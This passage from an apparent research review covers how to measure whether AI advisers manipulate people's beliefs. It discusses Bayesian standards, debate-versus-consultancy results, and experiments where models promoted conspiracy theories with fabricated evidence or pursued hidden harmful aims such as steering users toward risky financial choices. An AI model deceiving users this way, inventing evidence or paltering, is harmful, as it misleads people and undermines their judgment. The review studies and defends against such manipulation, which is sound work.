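The table shows that if half of the disagreeing consultants had been right, and judges had responded at the same rates, accuracy in these sessions would have risen from 50% to 62% instead of falling. Part of that rise would be regression to the mean, since some judges who started wrong would have corrected themselves anyway. But the sign of the published change depends on how many judges knew the answer beforehand, so it is poor evidence about how people react to disagreement.

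### How far a rational judge would move

An ideal reasoner's belief shift would be a useful standard for assessing real people. Suppose experimenters toss a coin to decide which position the adviser defends, and the judge knows this. Suppose also that the judge's priors match the real frequencies, so that positions the judge considers 60% likely are right 60% of the time, and that the judge knows how often advisers can make a strong case for right and wrong positions.

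Hearing which side the adviser is on then tells the judge nothing, because the coin decided it. Only the quality of the case matters. Say advisers make a strong case for 80% of right positions and 40% of wrong ones, and a weak case for the rest. A judge who starts at 50% should move as follows:

after a strong case: 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

after a weak case: 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

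The judge hears a strong case 60% of the time, so the average belief afterwards is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%. The average shift toward the assigned position is zero.

For any prior and any set of arguments, the judge's average belief after hearing an argument equals the prior belief. If *b₀* is the judge's prior belief in the position, the belief after argument *m* is *b₀* × *P*(*m* | position right) / *P*(*m*). To get the average, we multiply each of these beliefs by *P*(*m*), the chance of hearing that argument, and add the results. The *P*(*m*) terms cancel, and the *P*(*m* | position right) terms add up to 1 across all the arguments, so the average is *b₀*.

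A judge who isn't gullible about any particular argument can still depart from this standard by failing to count a weak case as evidence against the position. For example, someone who starts at 50%, rises to 67% after a strong case and stays at 50% after a weak one will shift by an average of 10 points toward whatever the adviser defends.

Inaccurate priors distort the measurement less if the adviser defends both sides equally often. Suppose judges think each claim has a 30% chance of being true, when half of them are true. With the same strong and weak cases, judges move an average of 2.7 points toward an adviser who calls the claims true and 3.1 points away from one who calls them false, so the two shifts nearly cancel. If every adviser called the claims true, the 2.7-point shift would look like undue influence, even though the judges were only correcting a mistaken prior.

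### Rational judges can still be steered

The zero-shift standard applies to beliefs, not choices. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Before the investigation, the courtroom judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts if that chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor can choose how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

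With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The conviction rate rises from 0% to 60%, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

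The judge's average belief in guilt is still 30%, because it rises to 50% for 60 defendants and falls to zero for the other 40. Accuracy also stays the same, since the judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 whether he acquits everyone or convicts 60 people, half of whom are innocent. The Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15, because the judge now knows for certain that 40 defendants are innocent. A follow rate would show very large influence, while belief shift and accuracy would show none. An experimenter who only sees people's choices therefore can't conclude from a high follow rate that those people reasoned badly.

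Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start with the same prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the theory to rational people who start with different beliefs, which is closer to most arguments between an adviser and a judge.

### Participants don't know the rules

The main objection to the zero-shift standard is that participants seldom know how the experiment works. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful. A quiz taker could reasonably assume that an adviser is right 80% of the time, since most advice people get is better than chance. Starting from 50%, this person should move to 80% after hearing which answer the adviser supports. The experimenter would record a 30-point shift toward a randomly chosen answer, but the quiz taker's only error is a false assumption that the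 experimenter did not correct.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can blame a bias for poor decisions only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best response from the information provided. They reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with AI help. Researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions in 39 of them, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition.

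Kovach and colleagues likewise point out that there is no single Bayesian answer when people don't know how an adviser produces its recommendations. But telling people how accurate the adviser is may not be enough. The researchers told about half of their participants that the AI was right 76% of the time, and gave its accuracy for people over and under 21. These participants updated their estimates in much the same way as the others. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, they said 68% on average, compared with 67% among participants who weren't told.

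Experimenters who want to use the standard should therefore tell participants that a coin flip determines the adviser's position, and check that they understood and believed it. Without this step, a shift toward a random position still shows that a dishonest adviser can exploit people's ordinary trust, but not that the trust was unreasonable.

### Excess belief movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test of rationality that needs neither an answer key nor any knowledge of the evidence people saw. It relies on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, also become more certain. Suppose a person gives a claim a probability of *b₀* before a conversation and *b₁* afterwards. Then

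movement = (*b₁* − *b₀*)²

uncertainty reduction = *b₀*(1 − *b₀*) − *b₁*(1 − *b₁*)

*Excess movement* is movement minus uncertainty reduction. For someone who gives several ratings, researchers add up the movement from each rating to the next. A Bayesian whose prior is correct has an average excess movement of zero, whatever the evidence.

Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

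With only one rating before and one after, excess movement simplifies to (2*b₀* − 1)(*b₀* − *b₁*). It is positive when beliefs drift toward 50% and negative when they drift away from it. C's judges go from 60% to 90% confidence in their answers, which gives −0.06. The test can therefore detect C, the adviser that only adds certainty, even when the right answers are unknown. B's excess movement is only +0.008, although B changes a fifth of all answers. A's is −0.012, but only because of the earlier assumption that as few judges as possible switch. If 25% of A's judges switched instead of 10%, with the same final accuracy, A's excess movement would be zero.

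The simplified formula also shows that excess movement is always zero when a judge starts at exactly 50%. The test would therefore miss an adviser who talked every undecided person into certainty. Augenblick and Rabin mention that a variant measuring drift toward a known belief would probably be better at detecting some kinds of bias. In a persuasion experiment, that belief could be the assigned position.

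Careless ratings create a false positive. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, explains that random error inflates excess movement by twice the variance of the error. If people typically miss their intended position on the slider by 10 points, the error adds 0.02, more than twice B's score.

Excess movement can also have causes other than manipulation. In a data set of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 political events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, though no adviser was trying to mislead anyone. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so an honest adviser with many weak arguments could cause excess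 movement. Researchers would need to compare a manipulative adviser with an honest one, as they do for belief shift.

*Martingale Score* (2025) introduced a related test for language models. Applied to people, the test fits a line to their changes in belief against their starting beliefs. A rational person's prior shouldn't predict the direction of the next change, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so people become more entrenched. Noisy ratings push the slope below zero, because extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time.

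All these tests require statements that are either true or false, even if nobody knows which. They could be useful for forecasts whose outcome is not yet known, but they don't work for opinions about what a government should do.

### Balancing judges by what they believe

Experimenters can avoid several of these distortions by choosing who takes part. In their study for NeurIPS 2026, which analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions, Carro and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic.

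Participants first chose which of two general statements was true, such as that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound. This sorted them into *grounded* judges, who were right, and *erroneous* judges, who were wrong. If one group was too large, a script randomly removed participants from it. Before and after a debate or consultancy, everyone answered a more specific question, such as what US policy on supersonic flight was in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

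| Condition and group | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy by 16 points, mostly by correcting those with false general beliefs. Consultancy lowered it slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The change was small because judges' switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. Of the 80 judges in consultancy, 34 (42.5%) changed their answer, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. The consultancy judges' average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after a debate.

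Debate judges started 10 points below consultancy judges, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so regression to the mean might explain some of their improvement, but probably not most of it. Random changes of mind would also have turned many right answers into wrong ones, but only 4 of the 92 debate judges switched from right to wrong, while 19 switched from wrong to right. A rough calculation from these counts gives debate a 19-point advantage over consultancy, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36. This is reasonable evidence that debate did better, though the size of its advantage remains very uncertain.

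Splitting the results by prior belief was even more informative when AI models acted as judges. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 either a correct or an incorrect general belief in its instructions. Its overall accuracy barely changed after the debates, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one, so the debates moved the model's answers slightly further toward the belief it had been given.

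Consultancy had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the incorrect one. This pattern would be expected if the judge often gave in to a consultant who was right half the time, since following such advice pulls accuracy in both groups toward 50%. The overall averages for debate and consultancy look similar and would have hidden this difference. The model had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so the results may reflect how it follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

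The 16-point gain comes from a balanced sample, which doesn't represent the public, so it doesn't predict debate's effect outside the experiment. But readers can use the separate results for each group to calculate the effect for other populations. If 90% of people held the correct general belief, and each group responded as it did here, debate would raise accuracy by about 10 points.

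## Comparison with better-informed judgment

Accuracy, discernment and the Brier score all require a known answer. When there isn't one, researchers can compare the conclusions judges reach after talking with an AI to those they reach after learning more about the conversation, such as what the AI was trying to achieve, which of its claims were false or what evidence it left out. If judges drop a belief when they learn how they came to hold it, the AI's influence probably depended on their not knowing.

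### Informing judges afterwards or beforehand

*Reversal after correction* is how far a judge's belief moves back when someone corrects what the adviser said. In the notation of the signed shift, *b₁* is the belief after the conversation and *d* is the adviser's direction (+1 or −1). If *b₂* is the belief after the correction, then

reversal = *d* × (*b₁* − *b₂*)

Suppose an adviser raises a judge's belief from 40 to 60 and a correction then lowers it to 45. The correction reverses 15 points of the 20-point shift, or 75%. A reversal of more than 100% leaves the judge further from the adviser's position than before the conversation.

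*Shift under disclosure* is the belief shift among judges who learn the adviser's aim or methods before or during the conversation. Researchers compare it with the shift in a randomly assigned group that talks to the same adviser without this information. If the shift is 20 points without disclosure and 8 points with it, disclosure removes 60% of the effect.

A correction tests whether people can undo past influence, while a disclosure tests whether the influence works on people who know about it. Ideally, either would remove exactly the influence that a better-informed judge would reject. Judges advised by A, who responded to good reasons, would keep their answers. The follow rate for B, which makes judges agreeable, would drop from 70% back to 50%. Judges advised by C would also keep their answers, but their confidence would fall from 90% to 60%, so researchers have to remeasure confidence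 as well as belief.

### The conspiracy experiments

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports using a correction in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true. The theories are therefore a good test of the measure, because we know which way better-informed judges' ratings should move.

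Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version, and Study 4 used four newer models. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every study except Study 3, where it was told to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Study and AI | Participants | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
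|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across all models in Study 4 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In Study 1, the promoting and debunking AIs had average effects of about the same size, and the small difference could be due to chance. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points with the debunking AI, compared with 7% with the promoting one.

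Participants in Study 1 rated the promoting AI higher than the debunking AI for new information (6.2 versus 5.1 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. They considered the two about equally unbiased. Study 2 gave similar results. However, the paper's pooled analysis of all four studies reports higher ratings for the debunking AI, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

After the second belief rating, everyone who had talked with the promoting AI received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. The correction cut belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below the starting level, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below it. One participant in Study 2 began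 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

The accuracy instruction in Study 3 cut the promoting effect by about two thirds. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. By a rough calculation, they account for a little under half of the reduction in the effect between Studies 2 and 3, and the rest came from weaker persuasion when the AI did argue for the theory.

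GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour. The other three models usually complied, and between 41% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini) of their supporting claims were false.

Participants in Study 4 were also asked to write a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After they talked with the debunking AI, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by about 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each raised the share who would post in favour by only about 9 points, and these increases could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. If so, willingness to post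 may be a rough sign of which new beliefs people would stand by.

### Corrections are also persuasion

A correction is itself a conversation with a persuasive AI, so not all of its effect can be counted as removing bad influence. In Study 1, the correction removed 141% of the promoting AI's effect, leaving participants with less belief in their theory than they had at the start. This looks like an overshoot, but their starting beliefs were not well informed either, since many had probably never heard the best evidence against their theory.

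Another possible standard is the final level of belief among people who talked only with the debunking AI. In Study 1, they ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while the corrected participants ended only 5.8 below theirs. By this standard, corrected participants still believed the theory too much, by about 6 points in Study 1 and almost 10 in Study 2, although by the other standard the correction had lowered their belief too far. Comparison with the debunking AI is also imperfect, because the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence.

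Participants may also have deferred to whoever spoke last. They had just confirmed that they had probably heard false claims, so a lower rating was the obvious way to show that they had understood. The third rating came immediately after the correction, so it does not measure whether the reversal lasted.

Costello and colleagues partly addressed this in Study 4 by correcting the debunking AI too. The correction again reversed the promoting AI's effect, but the debunking AI's effect survived. The correction therefore distinguished two AIs that had shifted beliefs by similar amounts.

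This result doesn't settle whether people defer to the last speaker, because the debunking and the correction probably both presented the theory as false. A stricter test, which none of the four studies ran, would give participants honest advice, then a misleading "correction", and then the truth. If the misleading correction changed beliefs as much as the original one did, the original reversal would be poor evidence that participants had become better informed.

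Researchers could also give the same correction to people who never interacted with the promoting AI. Their change in belief would show how persuasive the correction is by itself, and researchers could compare their final beliefs with those of people who heard both sides. None of the four studies included such a group.

To avoid ending with another persuasive conversation, an experiment could give judges a neutral evidence pack, a fixed summary of the evidence on both sides that doesn't recommend an answer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) comes somewhat close by including a group that received an "Information List" instead of a debunking conversation. In follow-ups one or two months later, debunking a theory about one event still had some effect on beliefs about later events. Those follow-ups measured the effects of debunking, so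 they don't show how long people stay corrected after an AI has misled them.

Corrections can also do too little. Psychologists have long known that false claims continue to affect people's reasoning after a retraction, an effect called the *continued influence effect*. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) explains that people need a coherent explanation to replace the false one. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments may have worked well partly because the AI could supply such explanations, for example that the trails behind aircraft are condensation. Only telling participants that a claim was false might have left much of the shift in belief in place, and researchers could then mistake this leftover influence for a considered opinion.

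### Disclosure during the conversation

The October 2026 experiment *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* informed people about possible manipulation while the AI was still trying to influence them. The 488 participants asked for advice on a topic such as managing money, and the AI had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering them toward high-risk decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative. They then saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic, and could click to see the wording, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

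Disclosure reduced the shift toward the AI's position by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. It made no clear difference to confidence, which rose by about 11 points in both groups. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the disclosure did nothing. Without an answer key, we can't tell whether either group's added confidence was justified.

The labels were more reliable than those a real product could currently offer, because they came from the AI's own plan for each reply. The researchers had also tried a classifier that read only the conversation, but its labels hardly agreed with human ones. The experiment therefore shows what good disclosure can achieve when someone knows which tactics the AI is using.

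After the conversation, the researchers told both groups what the AI had been trying to do. They then asked participants to rate the advice again, but not their belief, so we can't compare how far beliefs moved back after this correction with how far they shifted under disclosure. People who learned of the aim only at the end still rated the advice's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.2 among those who had seen the labels. The timing may have mattered, since an early warning can change how people read everything that follows. The group with labels had also seen specific tactics in the AI's replies, so it may have rated the advice lower because it knew more.

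### Disclosure can weaken honest influence

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effect of disclosure on political opinions. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including its aim and its orders to conceal that aim.

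| What participants saw | Shift toward the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, with or without a label. Revealing the aim and instructions cut the effect in half, with an estimated reduction for each of the 60 policies.

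The missing 6.3 points are not necessarily the manipulative part of the chatbot's influence. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and people may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones after learning that it was hiding something.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) showed that a warning can make an adviser less persuasive even when it tries to tell the truth. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to persuade them of the view most academic economists share, while remaining truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people were first told that ChatGPT's training data favoured the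 opposing political party, agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop.

Democrats and Republicans received opposite versions of this warning, so it can't have made both groups better informed. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, which suggests they became more resistant to it rather than just ignoring it. A smaller shift under disclosure therefore doesn't establish that the adviser was manipulative.

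As with belief shift, it helps to include an honest adviser for comparison. If the same kind of disclosure reduces the manipulative adviser's influence much more than the honest adviser's, the difference is better evidence of manipulation than either reduction alone. DISARM's 78% is much larger than the 28% here, but the topics, models and warnings were too different for a fair comparison.

### Whether evidence or rhetoric does the work

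If an AI persuades people with sound evidence, its influence should mostly survive disclosure of its aim. The November 2026 study *Just the Facts* tested this for AIs that argue against conspiracy theories, by removing possible causes of their influence one at a time. Its first experiment, with 1,290 participants, produced these average falls in belief:

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
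|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Much shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

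In a second experiment with 903 participants, a single message tailored to each person's theory produced an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the back-and-forth was not essential either. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still large among those who trusted it less. Deference to AI is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Telling people the AI's aim had no detectable effect here, although it halved the shift in the British policy experiment. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so disclosure may have had a smaller effect. The disclosures also differed. Participants here could probably guess that an AI disputing their theory was meant to change their minds, while the British participants learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, which is a better reason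 for distrust.

Debunking seems to have worked mainly because the AI presented evidence, but an AI can also persuade with invented evidence. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI that could make things up was as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Requiring accurate claims made the AI less effective at promoting the theories, but not clearly less effective at debunking them. The truth therefore seems to have an advantage mainly when the AI can't make things up.

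Even accurate claims can mislead. Costello and colleagues looked at conversations in which the AI promoted a theory. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three studies, belief in the theory still rose, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. The AI could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them, which researchers call *paltering*. A correction that rebuts only false claims would miss this kind of influence, so judges would also need to see what the AI omitted.

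### Choosing what counts as better informed

Researchers have to decide what the better-informed judge should know, and their choice can determine the result. In the British experiment, the comparison with people who were told they were talking with an AI suggests that the chatbot had no undue influence, while the comparison with people who were told its aim suggests that half of its effect was undue. Neither group was told whether the chatbot's arguments were sound, so fact-checking its claims could give a third result.

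The wording matters even when the information is the same. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical task what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong. Participants followed fewer wrong recommendations when this was described as the risk of error than when it was described as the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time is wrong 20% of the time, so a perfectly rational judge would respond the same way to both descriptions. Researchers who treat either group as "the informed judges" would mistake an effect of wording for an effect of knowledge.

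Omitted evidence is a harder problem, because there is always more evidence than anyone can read. An opponent or supporter of a policy could write an entirely accurate pack that brings most readers to their side. Letting both sides contribute would help, although it may give a weak case as much space as a strong one. The citizen polls that Hewitt and colleagues use are another possible standard, but they show what a group concluded after learning more, which may not be what a particular judge would have concluded.

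A researcher who chooses the standard after seeing the data could make almost any adviser look harmful or harmless. Experimenters should therefore state in advance what information they will provide and why, and ideally test more than one standard. The case that an adviser misled people is much stronger if its effect disappears under several reasonable standards than under only one.

### Preferences and values

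The measure is most useful for questions about what people want or value, where accuracy is undefined. People can still object to how someone influenced them, and they may take back an opinion once they learn how it was changed. The measure uses the judge's own later view as the standard, so researchers don't have to decide which opinion is correct.

Factual corrections can still help when an opinion rests partly on facts. Someone who came to oppose a policy because of an invented crime statistic may support it again after learning the truth. If the AI instead appealed to loyalty or fairness, there may be no false claim to correct, so researchers can only reveal the AI's aim or present competing values. Presenting competing values may harden opinions instead of informing them. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), some participants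 became more committed to their original position after a chatbot framed the issue around values that opposed it.

People would not necessarily endorse a change of opinion that survives disclosure. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which participants wrote short essays while an AI suggested phrases that favoured one side. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's side, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift.

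Informed and uninformed participants ended up with similar opinions, so by this measure alone the AI's influence looks as legitimate as that of a good argument. But most participants did not believe the AI had influenced them, and therefore had no reason to reconsider when they learned it was biased. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task. Researchers with such a record could show people their earlier and new answers together and ask whether they stand by the change.
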